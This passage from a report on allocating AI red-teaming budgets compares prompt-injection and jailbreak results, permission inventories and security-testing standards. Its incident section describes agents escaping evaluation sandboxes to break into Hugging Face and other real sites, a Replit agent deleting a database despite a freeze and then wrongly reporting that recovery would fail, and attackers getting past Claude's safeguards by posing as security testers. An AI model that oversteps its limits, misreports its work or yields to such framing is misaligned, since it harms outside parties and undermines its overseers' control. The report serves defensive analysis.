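- use sensitive systems or private data;
- change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it includes making changes as well as sending messages, so the rule also covers attacks such as wiping a disk.

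An email assistant could satisfy the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, working in a test environment with no real data, or asking its user to approve each draft. An agent's access can also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

| Deployment | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Changes or outside messages |
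|---|---|---|---|
| A. Homework chatbot | Yes | No | No |
| B. Refund agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C. Server-maintenance agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D. Research agents | Only if they read outside material | Yes | Yes |

The rule usefully identifies B and C as the deployments most exposed to prompt injection, but it puts them in the same class even though one bad command costs $50 in B and about $20 million in C. D could pass the rule and still interfere with the training of a stronger model without any attacker being involved. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that users may approve a warning without reading it. The rule is therefore better for identifying deployments that need closer attention than for deciding how much testing they should receive.

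### One model in several settings

The public agent-attack competition compared different models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of access. Anthropic's system cards report more direct tests for prompt injection, which keep the model the same and change the setting.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, which summarizes a later model's system card, adds browser results, and Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives newer coding figures. The latest browser result below comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. All the system cards date from 2026.

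| Model | Setting | Size of test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen control | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen control | 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Browser | 148 cases | 80.4%, or 7.4% with safeguards |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Screen control | 1 attempt | 0.43% |
| Mythos Preview | Browser | 148 cases | 0.68%, or 0% with safeguards |
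| Opus 4.8 (May) | Coding | 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 (June) | Coding | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 (July) | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

A deployer who tested Opus 4.6 only in the coding setting would have concluded that it was very hard to hijack, and would have been badly wrong about a product that controls a screen. The safeguards also worked much better in the browser than when the model controlled a screen.

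Anthropic gives one likely reason why browsers are risky, which is that an attacker can exploit an agent's ability to visit addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. But the settings also differ in how an attacker hides text in a web page or a code file, and the model may be more likely to follow hidden instructions in one than in the other. The results are therefore strong evidence that a deployer has to test each setting separately, but weaker evidence that a larger number of possible actions caused the difference. They also suggest a correction to the model of expected harm, which linked affordances to the share of hostile inputs and the size of the loss, because affordances seem to affect the chance of failure as well.

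The number of attempts an attacker gets matters almost as much as the setting. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten would succeed 38% of the time and 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The much lower actual rate at 100 attempts suggests that some targets can be broken in a few attempts while others resist many. A deployer therefore learns more from success rates across a range of attempt counts than from any single rate.

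Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic says that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting these attacks in coding, computer use and browser use. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, but by the rule of three, that result is consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%, and attackers will invent scenarios that Anthropic didn't include. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but its result is a good reason not to treat the problem as solved.

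Comparing results across cards can also mislead. Opus 4.8 did worse against attacks in coding in May than Opus 4.6 had in February, which could mean the newer model was weaker or Anthropic's attacks had improved. Many deployers have no such figures for their model. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single prompt-injection score for one setting, while Google published none for Gemini 3. Anthropic has continued to test coding, computer use and browser use separately, including in its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

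### An inventory of permissions

An owner can rank risks by access before running any attacks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, suggests asking what an agent can reach, how much harm is still possible with security controls in place, and what is the most consequential action it can complete before a person or another system has to decide. It emphasizes irreversible effects.

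C's owner can start with the phrase "administrator rights", which is far too broad to be one entry. Broken into parts, it might look like this:

| Permission | Worst action it allows | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs and files | Take in a planted instruction, or read patients' records | No, but further harm usually needs another permission |
| Restart a service | Take drug ordering offline during a busy shift | Yes, within minutes, but not any harm to patients |
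| Install software | Install a program that an attacker controls | Partly; engineers can rebuild the server but can't recover stolen data |
| Delete files | Erase patients' records | Yes, if the backups survive |
| Delete backups | Make the erasure permanent | No |
| Change accounts | Give an outsider administrator rights | Partly; engineers can close the account |
| Send data to the internet | Publish patients' records | No |

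Permissions can also be riskier in combination. Deleted files can be restored from backups unless the same agent can delete those too. OpenAI recommends testing permissions together for this reason, citing access to sensitive data combined with the ability to send messages outside. C's seven permissions make 21 pairs, most of them harmless, so an engineer could review them in an afternoon and choose a few to attack.

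The owner can also use the inventory to estimate how much testing is needed. Suppose C reads three kinds of text that an outsider could have written: log files, error messages and suppliers' support pages. Six of its permissions let it act on an instruction hidden there. That makes 3 × 6, or 18, paths from an attacker to an effect. Showing a harm rate below 1 in 1,000 on every path would take about 3,000 attempts without harm on each, or 54,000 in total. The owner shouldn't divide the attempts equally, because a path that ends in deleted backups needs more testing than one that ends in a restarted service. The work still grows quickly when an agent gets both new sources to read and new things to do, because the number of paths is the product of the two.

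### Removing a permission instead of testing it

If C stops reading suppliers' support pages, six of the original 18 paths disappear and 18,000 attempts are no longer needed. If it also can no longer delete backups, ten paths remain.

Removing access can reduce the expected loss with less work than testing. Suppose half of C's expected loss of $1 million a year comes from attacks that destroy the backups. Removing C's permission to delete backups would save $500,000 a year. To save as much by testing and repairing the model, the owner would have to halve the rate at which C obeys planted instructions, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Confirming the lower rate would take about 6,000 independent attempts without a failure. An engineer can confirm that the permission is gone in a few minutes by signing in with C's credentials, trying to delete a backup and checking that the storage system blocks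 the deletion.

The storage system itself has to block C from deleting backups. If C's prompt only tells it never to delete them, C still has permission to do so and the limit relies on the model to obey, so testers would still have to try to make it disobey. OpenAI recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, recommend restricting access as a way to prevent loss of control, in which people can no longer manage or stop an AI system. They focus on access because researchers don't yet understand well enough how a system's capabilities and propensities contribute to that risk. They distinguish affordances from permissions. C's connection to the backup system is an affordance, and its authority to delete backups through that connection is a permission. An owner should ask whether the task needs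 the affordance, consider every action it could enable, and then grant only the permissions the agent needs for its work.

They also ask whether the setting is high-stakes, such as critical national infrastructure, the military or AI research. D, the group of research agents, clearly qualifies, and a hospital's servers probably do too. In such settings, Stix and colleagues want the owner to use threat models and adversarial testing to check whether one failure could spread to connected systems. Their approach therefore reduces the need for testing but doesn't remove it.

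Restrictions also have drawbacks. A server agent that can't install software can't apply an urgent security update overnight. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can drive people to tools with weaker controls. C's owner might let the agent install software only from an approved list, and pay for testing of the remaining risk. Testing is most valuable for permissions that the agent needs, that could do serious harm, and that nobody can restrict much further.

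### Permissions missing from the list

Critics can object that nobody can list everything an agent can do. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking a coding agent running on Fable 5 to find out why an unwanted scrollbar had appeared on a web page. Willison left the room and returned to see the agent open a page in Firefox and later in Safari. Willison hadn't told it to use a browser and had thought it couldn't control one.

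The agent had a command line, which let it start other programs and write new ones. An inventory with only "edits code" on it would have left out most of the agent's access. C's owner should therefore build the inventory from the machine's accounts, credentials and network rules, not from a description of the job. The system should block anything it doesn't explicitly allow. If C keeps an unrestricted command line with administrator rights, the owner can't complete the inventory and should assume C could take the most harmful action possible on the machine. Testers can help by trying to get the agent to do something that isn't in the inventory. Each time they succeed, the owner either adds the action to the inventory or restricts the agent further.

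An accurate list of tools can still omit the consequences of using them. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that pays invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked for. The "worst action" column should record the effect on the organisation as well as the technical operation.

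### Retesting after a change

An inventory can also go out of date when an owner connects a new tool or a supplier updates an old one. OpenAI notes that an update may let a read-only connector write as well, and recommends blocking the new action until someone has reviewed it.

Future agents might also try to gain more access. Stix and colleagues expect that highly advanced systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting it. An owner can reduce this risk by requiring a second person's approval before anyone who works with the agent every day can widen its permissions. Testers can pose as the agent and see whether staff agree to a plausible request for more access.

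Sharkey and colleagues want an audit of every proposed change in affordances, including looser guardrails and wider distribution. They also want new evaluations when a developer changes the system prompt or the documents a model can look up, because a manual for hacking software could give a model skills it lacked. In its guide, OpenAI asks for a new security review only after "meaningful" changes. Auditing every change is safer in theory, but a deployer that edits prompts every day would either stop improving the product or turn the audit into a formality. OpenAI's approach is more practical, but it leaves the decision about what is meaningful to the owner, who usually wants to release the change.

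Counting paths would make that decision less arbitrary. Suppose C's owner has reduced its access to two outside sources and five consequential permissions, which makes ten paths. The owner then connects C to the hospital's email. Incoming email is a third source and sending email is a sixth permission, so C now has 18 paths. Testers should attack the eight new ones thoroughly, starting with those that could leak records, and repeat a sample of the old tests in case the new tool has changed how C behaves. A change that adds no paths may need only the sample.

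Changes to safeguards can matter as much as changes to tools. In tests of Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, Anthropic found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with its original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. An owner who replaces or switches off a safeguard can't rely on the old result, even if the model and its tools stay the same.

Removing access in response to bad results is also a change, though checking it usually takes little effort. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that internet access was standard in AISI's tests of hacking ability when Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and that such access is no longer standard.

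### A chatbot with no tools

A ranks lowest by affordances because it can only write text, but a person can act on that text. Someone with basic technical training who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon needs advice from a model and can supply the laboratory, materials and labor. Anthropic can't say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help such a person, so it protects the model as if it could.

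Sharkey and colleagues avoid this gap by defining affordances more broadly, to include the number of people a system reaches and the people who read its output on a screen. This makes their framework more complete, but it mixes tools with users. An owner who learns that a deployment's affordances have doubled can't tell whether to remove a permission or prepare for a larger audience. For dividing a budget, it is clearer to define affordances narrowly and use capability to decide how much to test for dangerous advice. Most of that testing falls to the model's developer.

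A's inventory would list only one permission, to write anything to a student. The worst result might be that it encourages a student to self-harm, which nobody can undo. A's owner can add filters but can't remove the permission without closing the product, so A still needs testers to hold long and difficult conversations with it.

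## The strength and motives of attackers

The inventory of permissions for C, the hospital server agent, lists what an attacker could make it do, but not how hard attackers will try. A bored teenager might give up after an hour, while a gang that locks up hospitals' data for ransom could work on C for weeks. If testers give up after an hour, they have shown only that C can resist the teenager.

The argument for using this variable is that a test should be about as strong as the attack the owner expects. A weaker test misses faults that real attackers will find, and a much stronger one costs more money to uncover faults that nobody is likely to reach. AI policies seldom use attackers' strength on its own. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close by including the question of whether people with realistic resources could consistently get dangerous help, but this applied only to models above a capability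 threshold. Security certification and bank regulation match tests to expected attackers much more directly.

### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria is the international standard for certifying the security of products such as smartcards. Its evaluators try to break a product and score each attack by the effort it takes. The official method is in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which gives points for five factors:

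| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw and attack | 0 for up to a day | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layperson | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for secrets that only a few people know |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for at least a month of access, or at least 100 samples |
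| Equipment | 0 for standard tools | 9 for several kinds of custom-built tools |

A product fails if any successful attack scores too low. The pass mark depends on its vulnerability-analysis level, which Common Criteria calls AVA_VAN:

| Level | Attackers the product must resist | Lowest score allowed for a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 14 |
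| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 20 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 25 |

Evaluators also search harder at higher levels. From level 3 they have to look for relevant attacks in conference papers and university theses, and at levels 4 and 5 they work through the design documents according to a plan.

The method includes an example of a terminal that unlocks with a numeric code. Codes can be as short as four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 3456. That leaves 5,026 possible four-digit codes (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040, minus 14 runs). The terminal locks after six wrong guesses but resets its count every five minutes, so an attacker can make 60 guesses an hour without locking it. On average, finding a four-digit code takes 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours.

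The attack in the example takes between a day and a week, which gets 1 point for time. It needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, so the official total is 1. The example also describes access as "easy", which is worth another point in the method's own table, but the terminal fails every level with either total. Slowing the attacker to five guesses an hour would stretch the attack to three weeks and raise the score to about 8, still below the lowest pass mark.

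The method comes with the caveats that its point values aren't mathematically proven and that several weaknesses which each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together. The scores are still useful because assigning them requires evaluators to state what kind of attacker they have in mind.

### What attackers want

Common Criteria doesn't assign points for motive but uses it earlier, when the author of a product's security requirements chooses a level. A strong motive can mean that an attack is likely, that the target is valuable, or that the attacker will commit a lot of skill and money. According to the method, motive is hard to turn into a probability of attack except in extreme cases.

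An owner can estimate what a thief would be willing to spend. Suppose finding a trick that fools B, the refund agent, takes $1,000 of work. At $50 a payment, the thief needs 20 payments to break even. If the shop reliably blocks the trick after ten, the thief loses $500. B's owner then has little reason to pay testers to look for tricks that cost $1,000 or more to find, and may gain more from checking that the block works.

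This reasoning fails for people who attack for amusement or out of conviction. It also fails when someone else has already found the attack. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) therefore scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, then adds the two scores. A jailbreak might take months to find but only a minute to copy from a forum. The owner of a popular chatbot should prepare for the most skilled person who might publish a jailbreak, even if most of its hostile users have no skill.

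Adding the scores can hide this danger, because an attack that was hard to discover looks difficult even if anyone can then repeat it. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" in a presentation on the limits of attack scoring.

### Testing banks against likely attackers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing. Testers study who is likely to attack a firm, then imitate those attackers against its live systems. The details are in European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which normally requires tests of:

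- banks that regulators have designated as systemically important, globally or nationally;
- payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the last two years, and electronic-money firms that did so or had more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding;
- central securities depositories and central counterparties, which hold securities and stand between buyers and sellers;
- the largest trading venues and insurers.

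Authorities can exempt a firm on this list if its risk doesn't justify a test, and can add firms that aren't on it. Article 26 of DORA requires a test at least every three years, though an authority can change the interval for a particular firm.

A test starts with an outside company gathering intelligence on the firm's likely attackers, which usually takes about four weeks. The firm then selects at least three attack scenarios, at most one of which may be based on a speculative future threat. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and longer for larger or more complex firms, without the firm's defenders knowing about it. If the testers get stuck, the few staff who do know can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. This partly makes up for the limited time, since a real attacker could take longer than 12 weeks.

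An outside testing team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. Together they must have worked on at least five earlier assignments. A firm may use its own staff if the authority agrees, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. A mixed team counts as internal. DORA requires banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly to use outsiders for every test.

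Three testers working full time for 12 weeks would put in about 1,440 hours, which costs $144,000 at $100 an hour, or $48,000 a year if the test is repeated every three years. C's owner has an expected loss of $1 million a year and would recover the money if the test and repairs prevented 5% of that loss. B's owner loses about $12,000 a year and would not recover the money even if the test and repairs prevented the entire loss.

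Under DORA, authorities choose firms for testing mainly by their size, their connections to other firms and how hard they would be to replace, with the threats they face as one factor among many. The expected attackers then shape the test scenarios. An AI deployer could similarly use severity to decide whether a deployment gets an expensive test, and the likely attackers to decide what the testers do.

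### Hours needed to defeat AI safeguards

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the effort attackers put into defeating classifiers, separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic later ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions. Attackers have since targeted a successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

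The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports how long an expert needed to defeat the biological-misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart.

| Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype | 183 active participants; over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public demonstration | 339 participants; about 3,700 hours | Four answered all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |
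| Anthropic's successor system | Over 1,700 hours | No attack got fully detailed answers to all eight questions |
| AISI's earlier system | 10 minutes of expert time | Universal jailbreak |
| AISI's later system | Over 7 hours of expert time | Universal jailbreak |

Chance could explain the difference between the first two rows, which look like a success followed by a failure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the prototype, gives a best estimate of 4,720 hours of effort, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find on average, attackers would find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. That calculation treats every hour as equally productive, which overstates how much beginners' hours contribute.

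The demonstration was also easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could fix them and investigate suspicious users.

Although the total hours are large, each person contributed relatively few. Participants averaged about 11 hours each in the demonstration and 16 to 26 in the prototype trial, depending on which estimate of the total is right. A determined professional could easily spend longer than that, so developers should also report how long the most persistent attackers worked.

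AISI's figures show a roughly fortyfold improvement, partly because the earlier system could be broken with a publicly known weakness and the later one required a new attack. But AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The improvement was also uneven. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that safeguards against biological misuse took about 5 hours to defeat, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. In 2026, AISI's red team, which Davies leads, needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

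Common Criteria's scale would hardly reflect the fortyfold improvement, because it gives no points for any attack that takes less than a day. An attack by an expert with standard tools, public knowledge and unlimited access would score 6 with or without the improvement, and the system would fail even the lowest level. A scale for chatbots would need finer steps at the bottom.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology. Finding such jailbreaks in every area tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

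The prices assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. AISI's testers often broke GPT-5.6 within hours, and ten hours at $100 an hour would cost only $1,000. These testers had inside information that most attackers lack, but the gap suggests that the cost of breaking a safeguard depends on the kind of attacker.

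### Guessing before release

One objection is that the owner has to guess who will attack before anyone has. A bank can look at past attacks on other banks, but a new kind of AI product has no such history. Owners also have a reason to underestimate attackers, because testing against weaker ones is cheaper. DORA limits this temptation by requiring that an outside company provide the threat intelligence and that the authority approve it.

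An owner who is unsure which attackers to expect should compare the cost of each mistake. If C's owner prepares for a gang and only teenagers attack, the hospital has wasted perhaps $144,000. If the owner prepares for teenagers and a gang attacks, one successful command could cost $20 million. It makes sense to assume the stronger attacker here, but largely because a successful attack could be so severe.

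Attackers' choices also depend on what else they can attack. Someone who wants weapons advice and can break one model for $58 has little reason to spend $14,000 on another, unless the second gives much better advice. C's backups exist only at the hospital, so an attacker who wants to destroy them has to get past C or the hospital's other defences. An owner can estimate attackers' strength more confidently when the target is unique.

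### Cheap agents and old estimates

Even a good estimate of attackers' strength can go out of date quickly, because AI can give attackers skills they lack. In its 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute found that AI models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested a model that could, for the first time, complete tasks that usually require a person with more than ten years' experience.

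AI could greatly lower an attack's score under the points system. Suppose an attack takes an expert (6 points) three months (10), with specialised equipment (4) and easy access (1). It scores 21, so a product with no flaw that is easier to exploit passes level 4. Now suppose an AI agent lets a merely proficient person (3) carry out the same attack in two weeks (2), with standard tools (0) and the same access (1). The score falls to 6, and the unchanged product fails every level.

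AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, the tasks would become about 23 times as long in the three years DORA allows between a bank's tests. That interval is therefore probably too long for an AI agent that faces serious attackers.

This objection justifies repeating tests more than it justifies ignoring attackers' strength. Testers can use the same agents, so strong attacks also become easier to simulate, and the owner can save human experts for whatever the agents can't break.

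More attacks also raise the expected loss, even if attackers become no more skilled. If cheap agents tripled the number of instructions that outsiders plant in C's logs, from 100 to 300 a year, C's expected loss would triple to $3 million. Under the assumptions of the refund example, that would justify about 1.7 times as many hours of testing.

### Harm without an attacker

The most serious objection to basing the testing budget on outside attackers is that some harm involves no attacker. In the UK AI Security Institute incident mentioned earlier, the agents under test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Such a budget would give almost nothing to D, the group of research agents, even though it faces this danger every day.

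D's owner can partly solve this by treating the agents as possible attackers. They already have expert skills, inside knowledge and constant access, so an attack that would be rated very difficult for an outsider might be easy for them. Testers can act as a disloyal agent and try to get past the monitors, much as a bank might test what a dishonest employee could do.

An account of attackers' strength and motives still leaves out honest mistakes. Testers who only imitate pranksters and criminals might never ask A, the homework chatbot, about student loans, even though its wrong answers on that subject cost students $26 million a year in the earlier example.

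## What incidents of 2025 and 2026 say about the variables

The four deployments used so far to compare the variables are invented. They can show how a rule divides a budget, but not whether it would have picked out real systems that failed. Eight failures from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check, based on how each deployment would have scored the day before it failed.

### Eight failures

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, and that no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly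 off, but OpenAI released the update because a small trial with users had gone well. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how a single email from a stranger could make Copilot send out private data without the user clicking on anything. The attack bypassed several defences, including a classifier for prompt injection. Security researchers reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously.

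In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, Fortune (2025) reported. He had ordered a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. The agent then wrongly told him that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data by hand.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected that September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security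 testers and splitting the campaign into tasks that each looked legitimate.

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, the Medicare Statistics Portal, in June 2026. It was working on a health research task at the time (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026), and it reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI took months to disclose the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

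In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had reduced safeguards and no internet access, and were supposed to work separately. They found flaws in the service that supplied their software packages, used it to reach the internet and turned it into a shared message board. Then they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to pass the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code in 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign of tampering with public models.

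Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and that Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. A wider search found a fourth. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. In one of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

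Also in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic described the wider group of incidents as unintended actions during evaluations and internal use.

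### How the deployments score

The ratings below are judgements, and another rater would change some of them. The severity ratings don't depend on the actual damage, which in most of these cases was less than it could have been. Capability is rated relative to the best models of the time. "Unknown" or "unclear" means a rating would be a guess. Some cells have two ratings because the owner's plan and the facts differed.

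| Failure | Severity | Codebase size | Users | Capability | Autonomy | Affordances | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | High | Unknown | High | Medium | Low | Low | None |
| EchoLeak | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium; no known attack |
| Replit deletion | Medium | Unknown | One | Medium | Low on paper, high in fact | High | None |
| Espionage campaign | High | Unknown | High | High | High | High | High |
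| Medicare portal | Medium | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | High | Medium | None |
| Hugging Face | High | Unknown | None outside | High | High | Low on paper, high in fact | None |
| Anthropic's evaluations | High | Unknown | None outside | High | High | Low on paper, high in fact | None |
| Philadelphia tip | Low | Unknown | None outside | Low | High | Medium | None |

Three of the failures had no outside users, and the Replit project had one. A testing budget based on the number of users would have given these four almost nothing. It would have given the GPT-4o update much more, but OpenAI had already run safety evaluations, expert checks and a trial with users. It had no test for sycophancy, and nobody can tell from the number of users which test is missing.

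A large audience seems to expose a failure faster. OpenAI realised something was wrong with the GPT-4o update within three days of starting to release it. Its security team took 11 days to notice the agents that had reached the internet on 8 July, and the Philadelphia tip took about two months to come to light. Three cases are weak evidence, but they fit the argument that popular products need monitoring at least as much as extra testing before release.

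Six of the eight failures had no attacker. The attacker in the espionage campaign was about as strong as attackers get. EchoLeak is the best example on the list of why adversarial testing is useful, because researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it before it caused any known harm.

A model's capability explains how much harm a failure did better than it explains whether one occurred. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the espionage group's targets involved models that were strong for their time. A small model with web access also caused trouble in Philadelphia, but the only harm was one piece of spam. This matches the earlier conclusion that a more capable model mainly makes a failure more damaging, although one small model is weak evidence.

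Codebase size is nearly impossible to test against these incidents because companies don't publish line counts when something goes wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents exploited flaws in an outside supplier's package service and in Hugging Face's own systems. Counting only the lines OpenAI had written would have left out both, which supports reviewing all the code an agent can reach, whoever wrote it.

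The remaining variables are autonomy and affordances. Autonomy was high in practice in six of the eight cases, and in every case except the GPT-4o update, the system could do more than talk to its user. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, traced EchoLeak to the lethal trifecta of access described earlier. ChatGPT had some tools by the time of the GPT-4o update, but the harm came from what the model wrote to people. A rule based only on access would have missed that failure, which affected more people than any of the others.

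The GPT-4o case also shows a weakness that all seven variables share. When OpenAI released the update, the product had the same users, the same tools and much the same capability as the day before, so none of its scores would have changed. OpenAI had tested the individual changes separately and they had looked beneficial, but together they seem to have made the model flatter users. A deployer can use the variables to help decide how much testing a product should get, but needs a separate rule for when to repeat it.

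### Access that the owners had not planned

Affordances look like a strong guide in the table only if they are rated by what the agents could actually do. An owner who rated the Hugging Face test from its design documents would have concluded that its agents could install software packages and do little else. Anthropic's testers believed that their agents had no internet access. Both deployments would have scored low and received a small testing budget.

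The mistakes differed in how hard they were to find. Someone could have found Anthropic's in a minute by trying to open an outside web page from inside the test environment. OpenAI's package service had a flaw that nobody outside had reported, so finding it would have taken a skilled attack on the sandbox. Testers should run the quick check on every deployment and reserve the skilled attack for deployments where an escape would be serious.

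Replit's freeze was an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to disobey it. The company's chief executive announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, which is the same kind of remedy as taking away C's permission to delete backups.

The espionage campaign is harder to fit into an inventory because the attackers connected Claude to their own hacking tools. They also reviewed Claude's findings before approving each major step. This made the system less autonomous than it might have been, but human approval protects outsiders only if the person giving it wants to protect them. For a product that lets users attach tools, the developer should therefore rate the most dangerous tools a user could plausibly connect and assume that a hostile user will approve everything.

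### Failures during testing

The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's four incidents happened while the companies were evaluating their models. OpenAI has described another evaluation, by the outside security firm Irregular, in which a configuration mistake gave models access to the public internet.

This is a problem for any rule that requires more testing when risk is higher. Developers remove safeguards for capability tests, and OpenAI (2026) says it deliberately left its newest protections off. Each extra evaluation therefore increases the time a capable model runs without its normal restraints. In the model of expected harm, those runs count as uses of the system, and some are hazardous by design. A laboratory that doubles its hacking evaluations without improving its containment may increase the expected harm.

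More testing would also have been a poor substitute for acting on what people had already seen. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The service failed on 4 July after the agents had used it heavily. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the next day agents found new routes.

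The lesson for D, the invented group of research agents, is to spend the first part of the budget on containment and on deciding who can stop a run. OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes and monitoring.

### Comparisons inside a single incident

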